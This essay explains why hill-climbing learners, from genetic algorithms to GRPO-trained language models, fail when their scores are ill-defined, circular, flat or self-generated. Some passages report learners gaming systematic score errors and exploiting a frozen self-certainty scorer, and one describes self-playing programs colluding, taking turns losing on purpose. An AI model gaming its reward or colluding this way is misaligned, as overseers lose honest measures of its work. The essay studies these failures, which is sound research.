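# Why Hill-Climbing Learners Fail When the Evaluation Function Is Ill-Defined or Noisy, and What This Means for Neural Networks and Genetic Algorithms

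## What does a hill-climbing learner need from its evaluation function?

Hill climbing searches for a good solution in small steps. It starts from some candidate, changes it slightly, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score went up. It repeats this, perhaps millions of times. Neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image recognisers, learn by a version of this method. Training nudges the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in whatever direction improves a score. Genetic algorithms, which breed a population of candidates and keep the ones that score well, are a looser version of hill climbing.

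The evaluation function is the rule that scores each candidate. People who work on genetic algorithms call it fitness, while people who train neural networks call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. The score steers a hill-climbing learner, which has no independent way to detect that the score is vague or mistaken.

In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky argued that hill climbing works only when the problem has the right structure, and he doubted that any such simple mechanism could produce a general problem-solver. Neural networks have since done much that his doubts seem to rule out. Either he was wrong or the successful cases happen to meet the conditions he had in mind, and we can't tell which without knowing what those conditions are.

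### The loop

Barto's *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space* breaks the method into three parts: a set of feasible points, which are all the candidates the learner may consider; a function f that assigns each point a number; and a neighbourhood N(x), the set of points that one simple change to x can produce. The learner looks for any y in N(x) with f(y) > f(x), moves there if it finds one, and stops if it does not. It stops at a local peak, which may not be the best point overall.

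Suppose a box has two knobs and one dial. The dial shows 20 − (a − 4)² − (b − 2)², where a and b are the knob settings, but the person turning the knobs doesn't know this formula. She starts at a = 1, b = 4, and the dial reads 7. She turns the first knob up to 2 and the dial rises to 12, so she leaves it there. She turns the second knob up to 5 and the dial falls back to 7, so she undoes the turn. Turning it down to 3 instead gives 15. Two more notches up on the first knob and one more down on the second bring her to a = 4, b = 2, where the dial reads 20. Turning either knob one notch in either direction lowers the reading to 19, so she stops.

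She didn't need to know how the box worked. She used only whether the dial rose or fell, so stretching or squashing its scale would not have changed the settings she reached. Climbing also takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. If each knob has ten settings, two knobs have 100 combinations and twenty knobs have 10²⁰, but a climber with twenty knobs has at most forty single-notch turns to test at each step. To show how large an exhaustive search can get, Minsky cited checkers, with some 10⁴⁰ move choices, and chess, with some 10¹²⁰.

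### Three kinds of climber

When the score varies smoothly with the settings, the learner can skip the test turns and calculate which way is up. The gradient, written ∇f(x), is the list of slopes of the score, one for each setting, and gradient ascent moves all the settings at once along it:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

η is the step size, or learning rate. At the starting point of the box the gradient is (6, −4), so a step raises the first knob and lowers the second by a smaller amount. With η = 0.25, one step leads to (2.5, 3) and a reading of 16.75. With η = 1, the step overshoots to (7, 0), on the far side of the hill, where the reading is 7 again, and the next step leads straight back. With a larger η, every step makes the reading worse. Barto gives the same warning about large step sizes in general terms, and adds that too small an η can make progress unacceptably slow.

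In a neural network, the settings are the weights. The score is usually a loss, such as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones over a set of training examples. The learner moves down the slope of the loss, which is equivalent to climbing the slope of its negative. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network's arithmetic. This takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, but it works only when the score is a smooth formula to which the chain rule applies.

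A genetic algorithm doesn't use slopes. The programmer writes each candidate as a string of numbers or symbols, such as the pair (a, b) from the box, and starts with a few dozen random strings. In each generation the algorithm scores every string and replaces the worst with offspring of the rest. Some offspring come from mutation, a random change to one entry. Others come from recombination, which takes some entries from one parent and the rest from another. For example, the parents (4, 7) and (9, 2) both score −5, and recombination can combine them into (4, 2), the peak, in one step. A genetic algorithm can therefore move further at a time than the person at the box, who moves one notch at a time. But it gets less information from each reading than gradient ascent does. It uses only one number per candidate, or only the order of those numbers in variants that choose parents by pairwise contests,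 so it breeds from the wrong strings if the order is wrong.

Policy-gradient training, which produces today's reasoning language models, falls between the two. The policy is the language model itself, viewed as assigning a probability to every possible answer to a question. Training samples some answers, scores each one, and adjusts the weights so that the better-scoring answers become more probable. Backpropagation can find how each weight affects the log-probability of an answer because the model computes that probability itself. The score only multiplies those slopes, so it can come from anything that returns a number, such as a set of tests for a piece of code or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key.

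The raw score makes a poor multiplier, because a reward of 0.6 is good news on a question where the model usually gets 0.2 and bad news where it usually gets 0.9. What the trainer wants is the advantage, the amount by which an answer beats expectation. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples G answers to the same question and compares each reward r with the group's:

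Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. With 64 answers per question, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without the usual first stage of imitating example answers.

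Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and a verifier, the program that marks answers right or wrong, gives two attempts a 1 and six a 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update only shifts the model from wrong answers towards right ones. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

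Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of the G answers in a GRPO group are right, the update equals the average direction of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, all multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. That multiplier is the group's standard deviation, and it is largest for an even split. Of two popular variants, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which squares the multiplier, while DAPO keeps the division and discards unanimous groups. The choice affects how much each problem contributes to learning. If the difference in direction is the same, a problem that the model solves once in eight tries moves it 66% as far as an evenly split problem under GRPO, and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO.

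### One number, many parameters

A reasoning model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the answer may run to thousands of tokens. The verifier returns a single 0 or 1 for the whole answer, so a 0 doesn't identify which token was the mistake.

Minsky illustrated the credit-assignment problem with a chess program that makes a million internal decisions in a game and is then told that it won. He argued that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only when the decisions are nearly independent, and that machines whose decisions are this independent are weak problem-solvers. He agreed with Allen Newell that the result of a whole game probably holds too little information to learn from in a reasonable time. They proposed breaking the task into subgoals and rewarding the program for achieving each one.

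Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg designed to learn to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran each one, and after a success made its individual instructions more likely to appear again. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with the others around it, so giving credit to instructions individually mostly rewarded the wrong things.

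Backpropagation fully solves part of this problem. Given the direction in which an output should move, it finds each weight's share of the credit. It does not divide credit among the tokens of an answer, and GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This can still work over many samples. A harmless phrase turns up in right and wrong answers alike, so the updates for it roughly cancel, while a step that tends to ruin the answer turns up mostly in wrong ones, so it is discouraged overall. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a method closer to Newell's remedy, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. It is unsettled whether finer credit is worth the trouble. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes token-level credit as difficult to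 get right and, citing several earlier papers, possibly unhelpful.

Averaging can handle the whole task, including the weights, as Minsky's survey shows with a set of "multiple simultaneous optimizers". Each control of a black box has its own small unit, which has no information about the other units. Unit i holds its control at a mean value mᵢ and adds a small random jitter dᵢ. All the units jitter at the same time and receive the same score E. Each multiplies its own jitter by the change in E, averages the product over time, and slowly moves mᵢ in the direction of that average.

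For small jitters, the change in E is about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ, where gᵢ is the slope for control i. Multiplying this change by dᵢ and averaging gives gᵢ times the variance of the jitter, because the jitters are independent and average zero, so every product dᵢdⱼ with j different from i averages to zero. Each unit can therefore recover its own slope from the change in E, which is the same for all units.

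Meanwhile, the other units' jitter acts as noise, which increases with the number of units. If the n slopes are about equal, the signal-to-noise ratio after T readings is roughly √(T/(n + 1)). To reach a ratio of 3, ten controls need about 100 readings and a thousand controls need about 9,000. Minsky called this the great virtue of hill climbing, because the sampling effort grows "in a sense, only linearly" with the number of parameters, while the effort of exhaustive search grows exponentially. But he immediately added that most interesting problems do get exponentially harder as one adds variables, because the variables act in combination.

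Later mathematics confirmed the linear growth for learners that can read the score at two settings under the same random conditions. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) studies learners that receive only noisy scores and climb hills with a single peak (mathematicians turn the hill upside down and call the problem convex). If the learner can take two such readings, it needs a number of steps proportional to d/ε² to come within ε of the best value, where d is the number of parameters. If it gets only one reading under each set of conditions, the number of steps grows at least as fast as d². Two readings help because subtracting one from the other cancels the noise they share.

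Linear growth is still a serious problem when d is in the billions. *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) reports that replacing the exact gradient with one score-only estimate multiplies the work by a factor of order d, and *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) says this dependence is why score-only methods are commonly considered hopelessly slow for large networks. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless tried one, an evolution strategy closely related to the jitter units. It makes thirty copies of a language model, adds random noise to all the weights of each, scores the copies, and moves the original along the average of the noise patterns, each weighted by how far its score was above or below the group's mean. It uses no backpropagation. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must find an arithmetic expression with a given value, it took a three-billion-parameter model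 from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. The researchers used the same settings for the evolution strategy on every model but tuned GRPO for each one.

In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that all thirty noisy copies can score worse than the original for most of a training run, yet the original still improves. Random noise damages a well-adjusted network about equally in every direction, since random patterns over billions of weights all have nearly the same length. The small differences between the damaged copies still reflect the slope. A plain genetic algorithm would be stuck here, because it advances by selecting better candidates and there are none. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's noise pattern, scaled down to a normal step, the model did improve, but clearly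 less than with the average.

In their simplified mathematical model, the sideways part of each step is longer than the uphill part by a factor of about √(d/N) for N copies, or roughly 15,000 for thirty copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. A learner can presumably tolerate so much sideways drift only if the score hardly changes in most directions, and there is some evidence for that. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), score-only methods needed fewer steps on tasks with a lower intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent directions that matter for the task), in some cases even when the model had more parameters. The tests used medium-sized pretrained language models, and *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* cautions that it remains hard to check whether the number of directions that matter stays constant as models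 grow. So the linear law probably applies to the number of directions in which the score changes, and a pretrained model may have few of them. This fits Barto's remark that hill climbing improves candidates that already have promising neighbours but is little help in finding such candidates.

### Minsky's three requirements

Minsky calls a problem well-defined if it comes with some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Theorem-proving and games with exact rules are examples. He notes that such problems are trivial in principle, since a blind search through all possibilities will eventually find a solution if one exists, and the only difficulty is how long the search takes.

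A learner without such a test can use a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two candidates. A comparator does not define a goal or signal when to stop, but the learner can still be told to "do the best you can in the time available", provided that the comparator's choices are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. If C beats A instead, a learner that always moves to the winner will go from C to B to A and back to C forever, recording an improvement at every step.

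The requirement people most easily overlook is a structure on the space of candidates that puts similar ones near each other, so that a good result suggests where to look next. Minsky calls this a heuristic connection, and insists that a comparator alone, "however shrewd", gives no improvement over exhaustive search. If someone took the earlier box, with its two knobs of ten settings each, and shuffled the 100 dial readings among the 100 settings, every reading would still be exact and every comparison correct and transitive. But a good reading at (3, 6) would no longer be any guide to the reading at (3, 7), and the person at the knobs might as well try settings at random. The structure need not resemble ordinary distance. In Barto's terms, the designer supplies it by choosing the neighbourhood N(x), and Barto regards the design of suitable representations as an essential part of building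 any learning system.

Minsky writes that hill-climbing "may do more harm than good" unless the structure of the search space meets certain conditions. It can do worse than random search, which at least spreads its trials over the whole space. A hill-climber concentrates its trials near its current position, and they are wasted if the score there doesn't guide it toward a better one. Friedberg's machine was a thousand times slower than chance even though its test of success was perfectly accurate.

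An evaluation function can let a learner down in these ways:

- An ill-defined score does not settle which of two candidates is better, or when a candidate is good enough.
- Where the score is flat, small changes leave it as it was and the learner has no direction to follow.
- A misleading score is accurate about each candidate, but its upward slope ends at a local peak or heads away from the solution.
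- Random error makes the score wrong now and then, for reasons unrelated to the candidate beyond whether it is truly good or bad.
- Systematic error depends on some property of the candidate, and a learner can come to produce that property for the sake of the score.
- A proxy measure tracks the real goal among ordinary candidates and may part from it among the unusual ones that hard optimisation turns up.

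## What happens when the evaluation function is ill-defined?

A hill-climbing learner will run even on an ill-defined score. The score may lack a test of success, a consistent ordering of candidates, a way to break ties, or a standard that stays fixed while the learner changes. Each of these gaps causes a different kind of failure.

### No test of a finished solution

Minsky confined most of his survey to well-defined problems, which come with a test for an acceptable solution. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, doubted that many real problems are like this. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

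1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state it might consider on the way.
3. It can represent every move between those states.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
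6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Even chess is not a fully well-structured problem. A best move exists in principle, but nobody can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate evaluation function. The move that scores best may be far from the move that wins. Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

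Simon's main example is an architect designing a house from scratch. The client supplies a number of rooms and a budget, and most of the other criteria turn up during the work. When the architect thinks about the heating, for instance, they recall that it must hold 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and that part of the job then has a clear test. Simon calls such a problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". A later decision can violate a requirement the architect met earlier, and some criteria may never come to mind.

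Simon argued that ordinary search methods can handle ill-defined problems, provided that a second process keeps retrieving new constraints from memory and revising the problem between bouts of search. A hill-climber only searches. If it is designing a house, for example, it improves the design on a fixed list of criteria, even if the design gets worse on criteria nobody listed. It stops when time runs out or no small change raises the score, whether or not the house is any good.

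People who train language models to give medical advice or write essays are in the architect's position, because there is no answer key. They often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have another model mark each answer against it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic marking, reports that incomplete rubrics degrade training only gradually, so a partial list can evidently still guide a learner. But more accurate marking can't fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. In one medical study that the survey covers, a strong model did the marking, yet judges who worked without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

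### Comparisons that run in a circle

People who can't write down a test can often still say which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot training relies on this. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, a network trained on their choices, gives each answer a single score for the learner to increase. This works only if the choices fit one ranking of the answers. They can fail to fit one even when the annotators are perfectly consistent, not just when they are careless.

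Suppose three editors rank three drafts from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the editors vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by two to one. Minsky's transitivity requirement rules out such a cycle. A hill-climber guided by these votes moves to a draft that wins by two to one at every step, yet it returns to its starting draft every three steps.

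This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied majority voting. Cycles can also arise when metrics take the place of the editors. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models by majority vote among three measurements, such as accuracy, running time and output length. Any single measurement ranks the models consistently, but in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, some trio of measurements produced a cycle. The search counted a subject if any trio gave a cycle on any three models, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often a given trio would produce one.

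No set of single numbers can reproduce a circle, since A cannot be greater than B, B greater than C and C greater than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if the set has no Condorcet cycle. The standard reward model, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

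P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when preferences don't fit this model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, given unlimited data and complete freedom to choose the rewards. An answer's Borda score is the average share of judges who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Each of the three drafts gets two-thirds of the votes in one contest and one-third in the other, so all three score one-half. The climber no longer goes round in circles, but only because all three drafts now have the same reward.

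A small change in the mix of editors also breaks the tie. If there are a hundred editors instead of three, and 34 hold the first ranking while 33 hold each of the others, A's Borda score is 50.5%, B's is 50% and C's is 49.5%. A learner that optimises this reward fully will produce only A, although 66 editors prefer C to A. If one editor switches from the first ranking to the second, the learner will produce only B.

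Liu and colleagues show that if at least three people each draw a ranking from a common random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But one cycle among thousands of answers may do little harm, so the proportion of triples of answers that form cycles matters more. Most recent measurements of this proportion concern language models used as judges. A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

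Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, not far from the rate coin-tossing would give. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. All these judges are well behind today's strongest models, which may do better, since Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, conclude from earlier studies that intransitivity is common and gets worse as judges get weaker.

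A low average rate of cycles can hide documents where cycles are common. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed cycles. But depending on the judge and the criterion, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, and in the worst document 30.4% of triples formed cycles. Thirty documents is a small sample, but the cycles were clearly spread unevenly across them.

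Averaging can also remove cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among whole chatbots once they showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged over all the instructions. Cycles therefore pose little risk to someone choosing between finished models. The risk is greater for a hill-climber, because it compares a candidate with slight variations of it, and judges contradict themselves most when candidates are close in quality.

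Consistency doesn't prove good judgement either. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge that picks a ranking at random and answers every question according to it will never produce a cycle. They therefore also measured how similar a judge's rankings were across runs. When ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, a Llama model gave the least contradictory answers within a run, but a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs.

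### Looking for a mixture that no rival beats

One reply to Condorcet cycles is to give up looking for a single best answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. They then look for the policy π* whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible:

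π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a choice that neither player in a two-player game can improve on alone. For the three editors, the equilibrium is to produce each draft a third of the time, and any rival then wins half the votes on average. With the hundred editors split 34, 33 and 33, it is to produce A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%, so one editor's change of mind barely changes the equilibrium.

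A learner that always trains against its latest version may still cycle on the way to the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a mix of its current version and the model that training started from. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium in the simplest setting, where each answer's probability is a separate adjustable number. The proof applies to a modified game that penalises both players for moving away from the starting model.

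According to Liu and colleagues, if one answer beats every other by a majority, the policy at the unpenalised equilibrium produces only that answer. It mixes answers only when there is no such winner. Halpern and colleagues also report that, among methods that use only anonymous pairwise votes, the mixture has the smallest worst-case loss of overall welfare, apart from lower-order terms.

However, the learner no longer has a ranking to climb. A perfect policy only draws with its strongest rivals, so a win rate of 50% can mean either that training has succeeded or that two equally poor policies are playing each other. Two people who ask the same question may also get different answers. The mixture reflects the three editors' disagreement but doesn't resolve it, since two of them would have preferred another draft whichever one it produces. Halpern and colleagues add that a new answer can shift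 the mixture even if it is almost identical to an existing one. The claim that no rival beats the mixture also depends on the preference model's predictions, which may be wrong.

### Different candidates with the same score

A score can be exact and transitive and still fail to distinguish between candidates that differ in ways the designer cares about. The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data.

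They introduce the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early counts show growth of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit these counts. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. Every pair on the line β − 1/D = 0.2 gets the same top score, so the pair a hill-climber returns depends on where it started.

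D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained fifty copies of an image recogniser that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated or low-contrast photographs. Classifiers of retinal scans also diverged on images from a camera type missing from the training data. All these networks scored well, and chance determined how they behaved on the unfamiliar images. More training on the same score wouldn't help, so the designer has to add a test on which the tied candidates score differently.

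Something similar happens in language models, which are much larger networks. Two models can have the same average score on a benchmark but solve different problems. Gupta and Joshi report that three models trained on self-generated rewards together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. The models' average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, so it did not reveal the loss.

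### When the score depends on rivals

In a game, a player's score depends on the opponent. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned largely by playing against itself and became one of the best players in the world in the 1990s. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair suspected that the learning algorithm contributed little to the program's success. They tested this by replacing the algorithm with about the simplest hill-climber possible.

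Pollack and Blair's network had 197 inputs describing the board, 20 hidden units and one output that rated the position. Its 3,980 weights all started at zero. To choose a move, the program rated the position after every legal move and took the best. In each generation, Pollack and Blair added a little random noise to all the weights and played the mutant against the current champion. If the mutant won more than half the games, it became the new champion.

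The networks improved quickly and then declined to mediocre play, because a few games don't reliably show which of two closely matched players is better, and lucky mutants kept displacing better champions. Pollack and Blair made three changes. They played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. After a mutant won, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the mutant's. They also raised the requirement for winning from three games in four to five in six after 10,000 generations, and to seven in eight after 70,000. If the games were independent, a challenger that wins only 45% of its games would pass the three-in-four test 24% of the time and the seven-in-eight test about 2% of the time.

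By generation 100,000 the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%, which they judged to be roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 program, though well short of his later ones. They also kept the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as fixed opponents, and found a general improvement against all three. These outside checks are essential because the champion changes only after a challenger beats it, and that can happen whether the players are improving or just cycling through strategies that beat one another.

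Pollack and Blair did not think the method would work on most games, and looked for an explanation of its success in backgammon itself. Backgammon has no draws, and even random play eventually finishes a game. The dice lead players into positions they would never reach by repeating their favourite moves. Most importantly, a lucky roll can reverse the likely result until late in the game. Without such reversals, a self-playing learner may settle into what they call a "mediocre stable state", in which two copies draw every game or take turns losing on purpose. They compare this to a student who gets every answer right and rewards the teacher for not asking harder questions. They hypothesize that backgammon prevents such collusion, but their experiment showed only that crude hill-climbing succeeded at this one game.

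In other games, learners that improve against each other can cycle. If the champion mostly plays rock, a mutant that plays more paper will beat it, a mutant that plays more scissors will beat that one, and rock will then win again. Czarnecki and others (2020), as described by Xu and colleagues, found that real games tend to be shaped like a spinning top, with most cycles among middling players and fewer among the very weak and the very strong. Champion programs for the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 therefore trained against a whole population of opponents. A strategy that exploits only the latest champion gains little against a population, because it must also do well against the others.

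### When the learner marks its own work

A language model can also learn without an outside opponent or answer key. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times, the most common answer serves as the key, and training rewards the attempts that match it.

Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second, so training pushes the model towards 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but it loses a problem it could sometimes solve. This probably explains at least some of the lost problems behind those flat averages. Once all the attempts at a question agree, learning on it stops whether the answer is right or wrong, as with any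 unanimous group in GRPO.

Majority-vote training works surprisingly well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. A wrong attempt rarely matches a wrong majority answer, so it usually gets the correct reward of zero. On AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

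Longer training on large collections of problems goes badly. In one study, training eventually collapsed with every self-generated reward, at the latest by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. The early protection depends on wrong attempts giving different answers, and training makes the attempts agree. Once they all agree, the rewards are right only as often as the majority answers are.

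Rewarding a model for its own certainty has the same weakness. When researchers used a frozen copy of the model to score certainty, the learner began to exploit the copy near step 100. Updating the scorer along with the learner prevented this for the 150 steps of that experiment, but training with the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods which stabilise training without outside information can delay collapse but can't correct an agreed answer that is systematically wrong.

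A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. When researchers accepted a majority answer only if a formal proof-checker confirmed it, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when it trained on true answers. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Weighting votes with a checker that was right in only 25% to 39% of its approvals improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested, but using the same checker to discard answers made the results worse.

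## What happens when the score is flat almost everywhere?

A hill-climber can have no slope to follow even when its score is exact, consistent and fixed. Minsky and Oliver Selfridge, another early machine learning researcher, described a common way this happens, which they called the mesa phenomenon. A small change to a candidate usually either leaves its score the same or changes it drastically, so the landscape is mostly flat plateaus separated by cliffs. For example, changing one character of a working computer program often breaks it completely, while a one-character change rarely fixes a broken program.

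Minsky thought that on really difficult problems, the deeper trouble with hill-climbing is "finding any significant peak at all". Many people supposed that the chief obstacle was the false peak, a local peak well below the best one, and Minsky agreed that false peaks cause trouble. But a climber on a false peak has at least improved on its starting point, and larger steps may free it. On a mesa, a flat region where every trial gets the same score, small steps produce aimless wandering because the climber cannot tell where to try next. Steps long enough to leave the mesa are so long that hill-climbing is "essentially ruled out". The one remedy Minsky left was to find a different heuristic connection, so that different candidates count as neighbours.

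### One rewarded string among 2ⁿ

If a lock with n switches opens at exactly one setting, the score is 1 for that setting and 0 for all the others, so a failed trial rules out only the setting tried. Someone who never repeats a setting needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 trials on average, because the right setting is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. Someone who picks at random, with repeats, needs 2ⁿ on average. Without repeats, 20 switches take about 524,000 trials, 30 take about 537 million, and 100 would take some twenty trillion years at a billion trials per second.

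A hill-climber does slightly worse than random picking. If it flips one switch at a time and accepts ties, it wanders and keeps returning to settings it has already tried. If it rejects ties, it never moves. A genetic algorithm has the same difficulty, since every string in its population scores zero and selection can't favor any of them.

If the score gave partial credit by counting the switches in the right position, a climber could flip each of the hundred switches once, undo the flips that lowered the score, and open the lock within 101 readings.

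In an intermediate case, the hundred switches come in ten groups of ten, and the score counts the groups that are entirely right. Most single flips still don't change the score. But someone who knows the groups can try all 1,024 settings of one group, keep the one that scores highest, and go on to the next, which takes at most 10,240 trials. Changing a whole group at a time is a different heuristic connection of the kind Minsky had in mind. A learner therefore fails on a flat region only if the region is too wide to cross by blind search.

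### What a network can represent

The standard example for neural networks is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so the bits are useless until the learner has all of them. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) made parity famous, but most of the book is about what a network could compute with perfectly set weights, and little of it is about learning.

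The machines in *Perceptrons* have two layers. Each first-layer unit receives some of the inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and an output unit compares the weighted sum of these values with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one first-layer unit receives all n of them.

The proof averages the machine over every reordering of its inputs. Parity depends only on t, the number of ones, so the averaged machine also computes parity. Its weighted sum is a polynomial in t whose degree is at most the largest number of inputs that any unit takes. The sum must be on one side of the threshold when t is odd and on the other when t is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as t goes from 0 to n, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n.

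The weights can also become enormous. Suppose each first-layer unit checks whether all the inputs in some group are on, and the final sum must be at least 1 for odd strings and at most 0 for even ones. For strings of n bits, the largest weight must then be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 537 million for 30 bits.

An ordinary network can still represent parity. For 30 bits, the first layer can have 30 units, each of which receives every input. Unit j outputs 1 when at least j of the bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If t bits are ones, the first t units fire, so the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − … is 1 when t is odd and 0 when t is even. A small network with small weights can therefore compute parity, if training can find it.

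### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested whether a neural network can learn parity by gradient descent. They picked a secret subset of positions in a d-bit string at random and labelled random strings by whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. Their network had one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent any of the 2ᵈ parity functions. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

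Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 2 and 3 exactly when bits 1 and 3 are equal, which is half the time. If the secret subset has 15 bits, a guess that gets 14 of them right is therefore 50% accurate, the same as a guess that gets none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner who guesses subsets gets no feedback on which bits are correct until it gets the whole subset right.

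A network's weights vary smoothly, so it doesn't have to jump from one pure parity to another, and its score can have a slope. But the slope is almost the same whichever parity is the target. Let p(x) be the network's output on string x, h(x) = ±1 the correct label, and w the weights. For the squared loss ½(p − h)², the gradient is

∇F = E[p · ∂p/∂w] − E[h · ∂p/∂w]

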